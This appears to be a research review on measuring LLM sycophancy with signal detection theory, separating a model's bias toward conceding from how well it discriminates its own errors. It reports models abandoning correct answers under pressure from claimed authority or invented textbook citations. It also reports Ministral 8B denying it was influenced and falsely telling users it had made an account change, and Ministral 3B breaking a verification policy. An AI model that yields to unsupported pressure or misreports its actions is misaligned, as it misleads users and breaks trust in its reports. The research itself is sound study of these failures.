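# Separating an AI system's bias toward deference from its metacognitive sensitivity

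## Why the rate of concession cannot show whether a model knows it is wrong

Large language models often change an answer when a user disputes it. The change may correct a mistake, or it may abandon a right answer to agree with the user, a failing that researchers call sycophancy. A count of changed answers includes both, so a high count could come from a model that detects its own mistakes or from one that yields to any objection. Signal detection theory lets researchers distinguish these tendencies by measuring how often a model concedes when its first answer was wrong and how often it concedes when that answer was right. From these two rates, they compute how closely the model's concessions follow its errors and, separately, how readily it concedes regardless of the truth.

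### The challenge procedure

Most experiments on the subject follow the same steps. The experimenter asks the model a question with a known answer and records whether the model is right, without telling it. The experimenter then challenges the answer in a user message, and the model either keeps its answer or concedes.

A challenge can be neutral, asking only for a recheck, or targeted, proposing another answer. Under a targeted challenge, the model concedes only if it adopts the proposed answer; switching to a third answer does not count. The wording should be the same after right and wrong answers, since it could otherwise reveal whether the model's answer was right.

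In 2023, Laban and colleagues found that a bare "are you sure?" reversed 46 percent of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks, according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026). *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) compared a request to reconsider with a user's assertion of the opposite verdict. Six models from 2025 or earlier judged 200 hotel reviews, half genuine and half fabricated. The request reversed between 4 and 11 percent of their verdicts, and the assertion reversed between 15 and 34 percent. After the assertion, verdicts changed from right to wrong in 19.4 percent of trials on average and from wrong to right in 6.1 percent. This split needs caution, because it implies that accuracy fell by about 13 points, whereas the paper gives 6.3.

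Newer models also concede, particularly to users who persist. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro) on 100 questions that each contained a false assumption. A language model played a mistaken user who made a new argument at every turn. The models endorsed the assumption on 25 to 51 percent of the questions within five turns, and on 65 to 97 percent within 25 turns. These figures include the 2 to 8 percent of questions on which a model failed to state the truth at the start.

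### Four outcomes, two rates

The simulated user in *SPINE* was always mistaken, so every concession after a correct first answer was a failure. Real users are sometimes right, and conceding to them is then a success. Each challenged answer therefore falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the user is right and whether the model concedes. The names of the cells come from signal detection theory.

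| | Model concedes | Model holds |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer was wrong** | Hit | Miss |
| **Answer was right** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate H is the share of its wrong answers that the model concedes, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of its right answers that it concedes. If w is the share of answers that are wrong, then

concession rate = w × H + (1 − w) × F

The overall rate of concession depends on both how often the model concedes when it is wrong (H) and how often it concedes when it is right (F), so the overall rate alone cannot determine both. It also changes with the difficulty of the questions, even when H and F stay the same. If a model concedes 70 percent of its wrong answers and 30 percent of its right ones, it concedes 34 percent of the time on an easy set where it gets one question in ten wrong, and 62 percent of the time on a hard set where it gets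 eight in ten wrong.

Many published concession rates cover only answers that were correct at first. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a written argument for a wrong option, using only multiple-choice questions that the model had first answered correctly. The models gave up between 17.5 percent (Qwen3.5-35B) and 97.3 percent (Llama-3.1-8B) of those answers. These are false-alarm rates, and there are no hit rates to compare them with, because the test did not measure how often the models gave up wrong answers. The model that conceded least may be a good judge of its own answers, or it may concede just as rarely when it is wrong.

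*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports how two models responded to pushback on both right and wrong answers. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 41.8 and 43.1 percent of cases. Under the same pushback, they reached the correct answer in only 12.5 and 14.0 percent of the cases where they had begun wrong. The second pair of figures is a lower bound on the hit rate (how often a model concedes when it is wrong), because it leaves out cases where a model conceded by replacing one wrong answer with another.

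*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) shows that two models can both concede to a challenge but differ in whether they give up wrong or right answers more readily. Huang and Zhang replayed stored conversations with and without the user's challenge and counted only the difference, which removes changes of answer that would have happened anyway. In one task, the model had to track two counters through many rounds of arithmetic and say whether the result was above or below a threshold. The user then claimed to be fairly confident of the opposite answer. This challenge raised the rate of changed answers by about 32 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 64 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 points, while Haiku gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. Both gaps are adjusted for whether the answer was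 the one the model usually gives. The direction can also change with the challenge. After a bare "Are you sure?", Haiku gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 17.5 points.

### Noisy evidence and a threshold

Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces the theory with the example of a foggy night. You hear something like footsteps and half see an outline, and you must decide whether somebody is there. The theory assumes that these clues add up to a single number, the strength of the evidence. The number is higher on average when a person is there, but it varies, so it is sometimes high on an empty street and low when somebody is approaching. You answer yes whenever it exceeds some threshold. Because the evidence is noisy, no threshold avoids every mistake. With a low threshold, you detect nearly everybody who approaches but raise many false alarms, while with a high one you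 raise few false alarms but miss many people.

For concessions, the model has to detect an error in its own answer. Suppose that each challenged answer has a number measuring the strength of the evidence that it was wrong. Over many questions, these numbers form two bell curves, one for right answers and one for wrong answers, with the wrong-answer curve centered at a higher value. The model concedes when the number exceeds its threshold. H is then the share of wrong answers above the threshold, and F is the share of right answers above it. The theory describes the model's choices, so using it doesn't require finding such a number inside the network. In its standard form, it assumes that both curves are normal distributions of equal width.

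The function z turns these shares back into distances. It is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. The threshold lies z(H) standard deviations below the centre of the wrong-answer curve, and −z(F) above the centre of the right-answer curve. Adding the two distances gives the gap between the centres, which is the sensitivity:

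d' = z(H) − z(F)

The criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres. Counting from the centre of the right-answer curve, the threshold is at −z(F) and the midpoint at half of d', and subtracting one from the other leaves

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

At c = 0 the threshold is exactly halfway. A negative c means a bias toward deference, so the model concedes more readily, and a positive c means a bias against conceding. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses the same two formulas for a related problem, whether a language model acts when it should.

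Landy works through a case with 60 trials of each kind, 47 hits and 21 false alarms. H is 0.783 and F is 0.35, so z(H) is 0.784 and z(F) is −0.385. Sensitivity comes to 1.17 and the criterion to −0.20, a slight lean toward yes. (Landy measures c from the centre of the no-signal curve and so prints 0.385; taking away half of d' gives the −0.20.)

A nonzero criterion is not in itself a fault. As Landy explains, the best threshold depends on how common the signal is and how much harm each kind of mistake does. For a baggage screener, missing a bomb does far more harm than opening a harmless suitcase, which favors a low threshold, though the rarity of bombs favors a higher one. By the same reasoning, a model that errs often and talks mostly to experts should concede on slight evidence. Higher sensitivity, by contrast, is useful at any threshold.

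If the criterion moves from one end of the scale to the other while the two curves stay fixed, plotting H against F gives a line called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC). Each level of sensitivity gives a different line, and a model's criterion sets its position on that line.

### Judging the world and judging one's own answer

The formula for d' applies to any two kinds of case, so a value of d' means little until one knows which kinds it compares. Psychologists distinguish type-1 tasks, in which the subject decides something about the world, such as which of two statements is true, from type-2 tasks, in which the subject decides whether its own type-1 answer was right. A model performs a type-1 task when it answers a question, and a type-2 task when it holds or concedes that answer and is scored against whether the answer was right. A model can do well at the first task and badly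 at the second. For example, it may answer most legal questions correctly and still defend its few errors as firmly as its correct answers.

Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, a guide for psychologists who study how people judge their own thinking, distinguish three properties of type-2 judgments, including metacognitive bias and metacognitive sensitivity. Bias is a person's general level of confidence, whether their answers are right or wrong. Sensitivity is how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Neither determines the other, since a person can be sure of every answer, including the wrong ones.

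Their third property, efficiency, is sensitivity relative to performance on the type-1 task. It is needed because the same person appears more sensitive on easy questions than on hard ones. Someone who guesses at random on two-choice questions gets about half of them right, and no amount of insight could separate the lucky guesses from the wrong ones. Low sensitivity then reflects a lack of information about the answers. The usual measure of efficiency is the M-ratio, which is meta-d' divided by the actual type-1 d'. Meta-d' is the type-1 sensitivity that an ideal judge would need to produce the observed confidence ratings.

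Psychophysicists usually label the cells the other way around. Fleming and Lau call high confidence in a right answer a type-2 hit and high confidence in a wrong answer a type-2 false alarm. Here, as in *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026), a hit means conceding a wrong answer. If conceding stands for low confidence, H equals one minus the psychophysicists' false-alarm rate, and F equals one minus their hit rate. Substituting these into the formulas leaves d' unchanged and reverses the sign of c.

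The relabelling also leaves the area under the type-2 ROC, AUROC2, unchanged. AUROC2 is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This happens exactly when the wrong answer has more evidence of error than the right one, so the two probabilities are equal. On the graph, the relabelling reflects the curve across the falling diagonal, which preserves the area under it. A value of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about correctness, and 1 means that it separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

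### Three models with the same accuracy

Suppose three models answer the same two-option questions and each gets half of them wrong. A user then challenges every answer by proposing the other option.

| Model | H | F | Concession rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70% | 30% | 50% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Y | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Z | 90% | 59% | 74.5% | 1.05 | −0.75 |

X and Y concede equally often, so a benchmark that reported only the flip rate would rank them level. Y corrects half its errors but also abandons half its right answers, so its accuracy stays at 50 percent. X corrects 70 percent of its errors and abandons 30 percent of its right answers, which brings its accuracy to 70 percent. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026), Kim and Flanigan found that models behaved much like Y on moral questions, following helpful and misleading nudges at nearly identical rates. On factual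 questions, the models followed helpful nudges more often than misleading ones.

Z concedes 1.5 times as often as X. Judged only on wrong answers, Z looks like the better model because it corrects nine in ten of them, but judged only on right answers, it looks worse because it abandons more than half. Yet both models have the same d', since their two curves are equally far apart, and Z only has a lower threshold for conceding. An instruction to be firmer might turn Z into X, but Z would then correct fewer errors as well as abandon fewer right answers. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) reports this kind of trade-off under pressure from other models, where stopping a model from following incorrect peers also stopped it from following correct ones. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) reports a compatible result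 across seven assistants, whose willingness to update did not by itself imply that they updated selectively.

### Four views on how to score concessions

The example's arithmetic is not in dispute, but it assumes that concessions are the right data and that two bell curves of equal width describe them. One view is that these assumptions are good enough, and that researchers should compute d' and c directly from the rates at which a model concedes its wrong and right answers. A second is that such a score varies with question difficulty, so researchers should collect confidence ratings, fit meta-d' and compare it with type-1 performance. A third is that researchers should avoid any assumptions about how the evidence is distributed and use a model-free measure such as AUROC2. A fourth is that a user's objection is itself evidence, so researchers should compare each concession with a Bayesian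 update, the change of belief that the laws of probability prescribe given how sure the model was beforehand and how reliable the user is.

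## The case for scoring concessions directly

A researcher can compute d' and c from concessions using only questions with known answers and a user message that disputes each of the model's replies. The method doesn't require confidence reports from the model or access to its internals. The other three views all require a graded measure of the model's confidence, which is either unavailable or nearly uninformative for many models in use.

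### Behavior in place of reported confidence

A researcher can take a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to its possible answers, or can ask the model for a number. The probabilities carry more information. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared the two on multiple-choice questions in four models that answer without a reasoning step. AUROC2, where 0.5 is chance, ranged from 0.62 to 0.80 for the probabilities and from 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence, depending on the model and the question set. But developers often withhold the probabilities. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not supply them, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 did not return them either when Ackerman (2025) tested those models in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*.

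Most models will state their confidence as a number when asked, but the number may hardly vary. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that in open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, stated confidence clusters at the top of the scale and does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. More structured prompts might do better, but the paper did not test them. Larger models have similar trouble. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on the task in its title. DeepSeek V4's confidence averaged 88 out of 100 with a standard deviation of only 5.2, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o tended to state higher confidence when they were wrong. In Basta and colleagues' study of concessions, stated confidence was mostly between 83 and 99 even on wrong answers, so they could not use it to sort their questions.

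Kumaran also examined what stated confidence measures. After a model had answered and stated its confidence, it chose, in response to a separate prompt, whether to show the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The median difference in area under the curve was 0.13 when models chose from a scale of labels and 0.20 when they gave a number. The probabilities did not reliably predict one better than the other. If stated confidence is mostly a forecast of whether the model will stand by its answer, a researcher could instead challenge the answer and observe whether the model keeps it. This inference is not conclusive, because declining to show an answer is different from dropping it when a user objects.

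Ackerman argues for behavioral tests on more general grounds. Language models learn from human writing, so they can produce a convincing account of their own thinking without drawing on any internal state. Animals can't describe their thinking, so psychologists let them skip trials when they are unsure. In Ackerman's version, a model either answers a question itself or passes it to a teammate, and it does best by delegating the questions it would get wrong. Many models did this, but only weakly. After controlling for surface signs of difficulty, the correlation between being right and choosing to answer never exceeded 0.3. Some models were very reluctant to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record. Such a general reluctance can hide whatever insight a model has, so behavioral tests need to measure bias as well as sensitivity.

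Concessions also affect users directly. Users need the model to give way when their correction is valid and keep its answer when they are mistaken, whatever confidence it would have reported. Researchers sometimes publish the rates of concession to valid and mistaken corrections without combining them. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) showed four small open models the answers of six simulated peers. Qwen2.5-7B corrected 98.2 percent of its errors when all the peers were right, but abandoned 95.5 percent of its right answers when all of them were wrong. These rates give a d' of about 0.4 and a c of about −1.9, so the model followed its peers almost regardless of whether they were right.

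### Seven models under the same pressure

Basta and colleagues applied direct scoring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and Mistral's Ministral 3 at 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Luna Pro is the variant of Luna that reasons more. Neither is OpenAI's strongest model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* recommends Luna for its speed and low cost, and GPT-6 Astra for the most demanding work.

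The questions covered law, health, business, computer science, graduate-level science and competition mathematics. Each model answered about 1,860 of them four times, once at the least random setting and three times with more randomness. A question entered the right set if all four answers were correct, and the wrong set if the model gave the same wrong answer all four times. This screening makes it less likely that a later change of answer is noise. It removed between 14 percent (Luna Pro) and 33 percent (Ministral 3B) of the questions that could be compared. Basta and colleagues then drew up to 150 right and 150 wrong questions per model from those that remained.

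A simulated user then proposed a different answer. If the model was wrong, the user proposed the correct answer, and if it was right, the user proposed a fixed incorrect one. The pressure took one of four forms:

- **Plain disagreement:** the user says the answer is wrong, in some conversations after mentioning being a student, a manager or a government regulator.
- **Authority:** the user claims expertise, from working in the field up to being a recognised authority on it.
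- **Citation:** the user names a textbook that supposedly supports the proposed answer.
- **Persistence:** the user repeats the proposed answer for up to five turns.

The first three forms grew stronger over three turns, in an order based on four people's ratings. No message contained an argument or a fact about the question, so the model could judge the proposal only by working through the question again or trusting the user. The textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong. In business, the real ones included Hull's *Options, Futures and Other Derivatives*, and the invented ones included *Applied Valuation and Market Practice*. A conversation ended when the model adopted the proposed answer, switched to a third one or refused.

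As a neutral control, the user asked the model to double-check its answer without proposing a different one. The models then changed 0 to 21 percent of their right answers and 3 to 40 percent of their wrong ones. All four forms of pressure produced more concessions than the control in every model and in both sets, so reconsideration alone does not explain the concessions.

### What d' and c add to the rates

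The table gives the results for plain disagreement and for citations.

| Model | Plain: F | H | d' | c | Citation: F | H | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 2.8% | 39.5% | 1.63 | 1.08 | 14.0% | 69.7% | 1.58 | 0.28 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.0% | 46.0% | 1.64 | 0.92 | 14.0% | 66.7% | 1.50 | 0.32 |
| Ministral 14B | 52.7% | 83.0% | 0.89 | −0.51 | 78.0% | 86.4% | 0.32 | −0.93 |
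| Ministral 8B | 55.5% | 83.9% | 0.85 | −0.56 | 80.7% | 90.5% | 0.44 | −1.08 |
| Ministral 3B | 74.0% | 89.6% | 0.62 | −0.95 | 74.0% | 85.9% | 0.43 | −0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55.3% | 79.1% | 0.68 | −0.47 | 97.3% | 92.7% | −0.45 | −1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.8% | 99.1% | unreadable | unreadable | 96.0% | 98.0% | unreadable | unreadable |

The GPT-6 models rank last if they are scored only on corrected errors. Under plain disagreement, they gave up fewer than half of their wrong answers. But they also gave up almost none of their right answers, and their d' was between 1.5 and 1.8 under all four forms of pressure. The Ministral models and DeepSeek corrected at least 79 percent of their errors under every form, but they also gave up at least 53 percent of their right answers. Their d' stayed below 0.9, and their c was always negative.

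The results for Luna Pro are the strongest argument for the method. Under plain disagreement, the model conceded 39.5 percent of its wrong answers and 2.8 percent of its right ones, and under persistence it conceded 82.8 and 21.3 percent. Although both rates rose sharply, d' barely changed, from 1.63 to 1.72, while c fell from 1.08 to −0.07. This is what the theory predicts if persistence, with its extra turns, only lowers the threshold for conceding. The margin of error on each d' is several tenths, so sensitivity could still have changed moderately.

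Llama conceded in 96 to 100 percent of conversations in both sets. The function z rises so steeply near 100 percent that a few conversations can greatly change d', so Basta and colleagues treat Llama's d' values as uninterpretable. They can still attribute the concessions to the pressure, because Llama changed only 4 percent of its right answers when the user just asked it to double-check.

Basta and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates for the other models have limits too. H and F come from different questions, so if a model's errors fall on harder ones, d' partly reflects question difficulty. The screening left out questions on which a model wavers, but a user's objection might matter most on those questions, and d' may differ there. The formulas also assume that the evidence for right and wrong answers varies equally, which the study did not test. Comparing c between models requires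 further care because each model had its own two sets of questions. According to *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, a criterion computed from right-or-wrong labels depends on a benchmark's mix of examples and does not share a zero point with other benchmarks.

### The effect of citing a source

Citations made five of the seven models (both GPT-6 models, DeepSeek, and Ministral 8B and 14B) more willing to concede than plain disagreement did. For this comparison, Basta and colleagues used only the plain disagreements in which the user stated no identity, so the shifts are smaller than the table suggests. The largest drop in c was 0.93, for DeepSeek, and the smallest was 0.23, for GPT-6 Luna.

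Citations also lowered d' in DeepSeek and all three Ministral models. DeepSeek abandoned 97.3 percent of its right answers when users cited books that do not exist. Its d' of −0.45 suggests that it yielded slightly more often to wrong users than to right ones, but the 95 percent interval runs from −1.08 to 0.05, so it may instead have stopped distinguishing between them.

The books were real only when the user was right, so the study cannot separate the effect of a genuine source from the effect of a correct proposal. A model that recognised the real textbooks would have had an extra clue to who was right, which should have raised its d'. In these four models d' fell instead, so the design flaw makes the harm from citations harder to dismiss. The flaw casts more doubt on the GPT-6 results, because that clue may partly explain why those models' d' held steady under citation.

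More forceful wording had much less effect than a citation. Ministral 14B was the only model that conceded more often as the rated strength of the message rose. In the GPT-6 models, each additional point of rated strength roughly halved the odds of a concession. When models conceded, they usually did so early, and the chance of conceding was highest at the first turn in 55 of 56 combinations of model, pressure and question set.

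After each conversation, the researchers also asked the model whether the user's message had changed its answer. Ministral 8B denied any influence after 30.5 percent of the concessions where it abandoned a right answer, even though nothing else could have prompted the change. The figure is rough because human coders agreed only moderately on how to classify these explanations, but it is another reason to score a model's behavior rather than its explanation of that behavior.

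### An instruction to revise only on evidence

Basta and colleagues then tried to improve the models' discrimination with a system prompt they call evidence-gated revision. If the user only insists, claims expertise or reports that others agree, the model should re-check its answer and keep it if the check supports it. If the user gives an argument or a fact, the model should rework the problem and change its answer only if the argument is sound. If the user disagrees without giving a reason, the model should ask for one.

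The researchers replayed the same conversations with GPT-6 Luna, Llama and Ministral 3B under three prompts: this instruction, a standard prompt, and a short warning not to simply agree with the user. With the instruction, Luna conceded less often whether its answer was right or wrong. When the user claimed authority, its concessions fell from 6.7 to 0.7 percent on right answers and from 60.8 to 31.9 percent on wrong ones. Its c rose by 0.82 with no reliable gain in d', and under plain disagreement its d' fell by 0.37. Ministral 3B improved on neither measure. When the user claimed authority, it abandoned 78 percent of its right answers with the instruction and 62 percent without it. Its d' also fell by 0.50, though this drop was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

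The instruction to weigh evidence improved only Llama's discrimination. When the user claimed authority, Llama's concessions fell from 97 to 11 percent on right answers and from 99 to 38 percent on wrong ones. Part of the measured gain in d' therefore came from moving away from rates near 100 percent, where d' cannot be interpreted, and the short warning did just as well on d'. The instruction improved on the warning only under citation, where d' was 0.93 higher. Llama gave up 70 percent of its right answers and 96.5 percent of its wrong ones with the instruction, compared with 89.3 and 94.3 percent with the warning. The cited books were real only when the user was right, so Llama may have seemed more selective because, when told to weigh evidence, it gave more weight to titles it recognised.

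The instruction mostly changed c, which is unsurprising. It told models to require more evidence before conceding, but the user's messages contained none, so d' could rise only if re-checking exposed more errors. The scripted user also never answered clarifying questions, so a model that followed the instruction and asked for a reason got none. This would lower concessions whether the user was right or wrong. A fairer test would use a user who replies with an argument.

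Other attempts to make models firmer have had similar results. Qu and colleagues found that prompting models to reflect before revising made them less willing to change their answers overall. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports that interventions against unsupported yielding often reduced justified updating too.

A shift in c can still be worth having. If users claiming authority challenged equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the instruction would lower Luna's accuracy after the challenge from about 77 to 66 percent, because it would block so many corrections. But only about one in ten of Luna's stable answers was wrong. If users challenged all of those answers, accuracy would rise from about 90 to 92 percent. (Both calculations ignore switches to a third answer.)

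### From answers to actions

Direct scoring applies to an agent's actions as well as its answers. In their second study, Basta and colleagues had the same seven models act as customer-support agents in thirty invented account-recovery cases. A user asked to change the email address on an account. The company's policy allowed this only if the system reported that the user had entered a valid verification code, and the model saw that report in the first message. The user then pressed for the change by claiming authority, saying that others agreed, citing a source or repeating the request. Making the change without valid verification counts as a false alarm, and making it for a verified user counts as a hit.

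Five models (both GPT-6 models, Ministral 14B, DeepSeek and Llama) never made the change, or said they had made it, without valid verification in 960 conversations each. They carried out at least 98 percent of the verified requests. DeepSeek and Llama had been among the models most likely to abandon right answers, so yielding on answers did not predict policy violations.

The two smallest models did worse. Ministral 3B made the change without valid verification in 58 of the 672 conversations that passed the study's screening, and 45 of those 58 followed a claim of authority. Ministral 8B rarely broke the policy, but it refused half of the verified users. In another 20 percent of verified requests, it falsely told the user that it had made the change, a failure that neither H nor F measures.

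Signal detection theory offers an explanation for why the two studies differ. In the question-answering study, the model had to work out for itself whether the user was right. In the account-recovery study, it had a system report that settled the question, so the two kinds of case were easy to tell apart. When the evidence distributions for the two kinds are far apart, a model can have a low threshold for conceding and still make almost no mistakes. Even Ministral 3B, the worst performer, has a d' of about 3.3 when computed from its actions across all thirty cases, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 when it was defending its answers. Llama's lack of errors therefore shows that it can follow an explicit verdict under pressure. The study used only one type of scenario, always with a reliable report, so it doesn't show how Llama would act if it had to judge a user's entitlement for itself.

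## The case for meta-d'

Psychophysicists have computed the same score, z(H) − z(F), from people's confidence ratings. They call it type-2 d', and several have criticised it because it changes with a person's willingness to express doubt, an influence it should remove. Fleming and Lau explain this fault with a 2003 result from Galvin and colleagues. If the evidence for an answer follows two normal curves of equal width, the evidence about whether that answer was right cannot also follow two such curves. Meta-d' avoids the fault by starting from the curves for the answer and using them to derive the curves for whether it was right.

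### Why right and wrong answers do not form two bell curves

In the standard theory, a respondent faces a question with two options, A and B, each true half the time, and has a number x that measures how strongly the evidence favors B over A. This number follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of d'/2 when B is true or −d'/2 when A is true. The respondent answers B if x is above zero and A otherwise. The farther x is from zero, the surer the respondent should be, because values near zero are about equally common under both options.

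When the respondent answers B, x is above the threshold of zero. The right answers come from the part of the B curve above zero, and the wrong ones from the part of the A curve above zero, so each group is a bell curve with one side cut off. With a d' of 1, the right answers make up 69 percent of the B curve, including its peak. The wrong answers make up only 31 percent of the A curve, a tail that is thickest at the threshold and thins out steadily. Right answers lie 1.01 from the threshold on average, with a standard deviation of 0.70, and wrong answers lie 0.64 from it, with a standard deviation of 0.52. Direct scoring wrongly treats both groups as normal curves of equal width.

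### One observer, several scores

An ideal observer is an imaginary respondent that uses all the information in x, so it knows as much about its own errors as its evidence allows. Suppose that, when challenged, it concedes whenever x lies within a distance k of the threshold. A larger k makes it readier to concede and changes nothing else. Writing Φ(x) for the share of the standard normal distribution below x (the inverse of z), the two rates are

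H = [Φ(k + d'/2) − Φ(d'/2)] / [1 − Φ(d'/2)]

F = [Φ(k − d'/2) − Φ(−d'/2)] / Φ(d'/2)

Each denominator is the share of a curve that lies on the chosen side of the threshold, and each numerator is the part of that share within k of the threshold. When d' and k are both 1, H is (0.933 − 0.691) / 0.309, or 0.78, and F is (0.691 − 0.309) / 0.691, or 0.55. The table gives this case and three others.

| Type-1 d' | k | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | Type-2 d' |
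|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.313 | 0.162 | −0.486 | −0.985 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.783 | 0.554 | 0.784 | 0.135 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.980 | 0.903 | 2.051 | 1.301 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.857 | 0.406 | 1.065 | −0.239 | 1.30 |

As k goes from 0.3 to 2, type-2 d' rises by half for the observer with a type-1 d' of 1, even though that observer gets no better at recognizing its errors. The observer with a type-1 d' of 2 scores twice as high at the same k, although both make perfect use of their evidence. Type-2 d' therefore depends on how readily a respondent concedes and how well it answers the questions, as well as on how well it judges its answers.

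Barrett, Dienes and Seth (2013), in *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models*, mapped this dependence across many thresholds. For an observer with a type-1 d' of 1, they found that type-2 d' is 0.40 when k is 0.1, and 0.95 when the observer leans strongly toward one answer and sets its confidence thresholds unevenly. Every rate stays between 5 and 95 percent in both cases, so extreme rates do not explain the difference. With more extreme thresholds, type-2 d' can be negative or exceed the type-1 d'. Barrett and colleagues also report that Evans and Azzopardi (2007) found in experiments that type-2 d' varied strongly with response bias.

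The flaw affects the best evidence for direct scoring, GPT-6 Luna Pro's steady d' under persistence, which had looked like a pure shift of threshold. An ideal observer's type-2 d' would have risen as it became readier to concede, so the steady value suggests that persistence reduced the model's discrimination somewhat. Solving the two formulas for the type-1 d' that would reproduce Luna Pro's rates gives about 3.4 under plain disagreement and 2.8 under persistence. This calculation is only an illustration, because the questions had more than two possible answers and the sample was so small that the whole drop could be chance.

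The objection also assumes that the respondent decides whether to concede using the same evidence it used to answer. A model that works through the question again after a challenge gathers new evidence, and Galvin's result doesn't determine the shape of the curves for that evidence, which might be closer to normal or further from it. A researcher needs more than one pair of rates to find out.

### From one pair of rates to a curve

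A graded response supplies more pairs. Suppose the ideal observer with a d' of 1 chooses among four responses to a challenge, with boundaries at distances of 0.3, 1 and 2 from its threshold. Over 10,000 questions it would respond about as follows:

| | Firm hold | Doubtful hold | Partial concession | Full concession | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answers** | 668 | 2,417 | 2,707 | 1,122 | 6,914 |
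| **Wrong answers** | 62 | 606 | 1,451 | 967 | 3,086 |

If only full concessions count as conceding, H is 967 / 3,086, or 0.31, and F is 1,122 / 6,914, or 0.16. Adding the partial concessions raises H to 0.78 and F to 0.55, and adding the doubtful holds raises them to 0.98 and 0.90. These are the pairs from the earlier table. Plotting H against F for every cut gives the type-2 ROC, so the three scores of 0.50, 0.65 and 0.75 came from points on a single curve.

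The area under that curve, AUROC2, corrects one fault of type-2 d'. A respondent that becomes readier to concede moves along the curve without changing the area, and the calculation doesn't assume how the evidence is distributed. A simple correlation between confidence and correctness, by contrast, can be distorted by bias. Fleming and Lau give the example of someone so humble that they rate every answer as low in confidence, which makes the correlation uninformative however well they sense their mistakes.

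AUROC2 still depends on type-1 performance. Calculated from the same curves on a continuous scale, it is about 0.66 for an ideal observer with a d' of 1 and about 0.80 for one with a d' of 2, although both judge their own answers as well as their evidence allows. The second observer has stronger evidence, which tends to lie further from the threshold when its answer is right and closer when its answer is wrong. AUROC2 also changes if the respondent favors one of the two options. A researcher comparing models on AUROC2 alone could therefore mistake a more knowledgeable model for one that is better at judging its own answers.

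Fleming and Lau describe one remedy, which is to adjust the task's difficulty until every subject performs equally well, and only then compare the areas. For language models this would mean choosing a separate set of questions for each model, so the questions would also differ in content. The alternative is to calculate how much type-2 performance a given type-1 performance allows.

### How to fit meta-d'

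An ideal observer's d' and threshold determine the type-2 ROC for each of its answers, so one can work backwards from an observed curve to the d' that would have produced it. Maniscalco and Lau (2014) set out the full method in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*. Here, a firm hold counts as high confidence and a full concession as low confidence.

1. Compute the type-1 d' and c from the answers alone, treating B as the signal. The type-1 hit rate is the share of questions with B as the truth that the respondent answers B, and the type-1 false-alarm rate is the share with A as the truth that it answers B. Divide c by d' to get the relative criterion, c'.
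2. Pick a trial value m for meta-d'. Imagine an ideal observer whose d' is m, and place its threshold between A and B at m × c'.
3. Give this observer confidence thresholds on each side, one fewer per side than the scale has levels. They can lie anywhere as long as they stay in order.
4. Calculate how often the observer would use each level, separately for each combination of true option and answer. For a right B answer, the probability of level y is

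   P(y) = [Φ(t₂ − m/2) − Φ(t₁ − m/2)] / [1 − Φ(m × c' − m/2)]

   where t₁ and t₂ are the lower and upper boundaries of that level. The three other combinations have similar formulas.
5. Multiply the logarithm of each probability by the number of times the real respondent produced that outcome, and add up the results. The total is the log-likelihood, which is higher the better the imaginary observer matches the data. A computer varies m and the confidence thresholds until it finds the maximum. The value of m at that point is meta-d'.

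The fit returns the observer's own d' for every row of the earlier table, so the M-ratio (meta-d' over d') is 1 whatever the value of k. Barrett and colleagues also show graphically that as the observer grows less confident, type-2 d' rises while meta-d' stays level.

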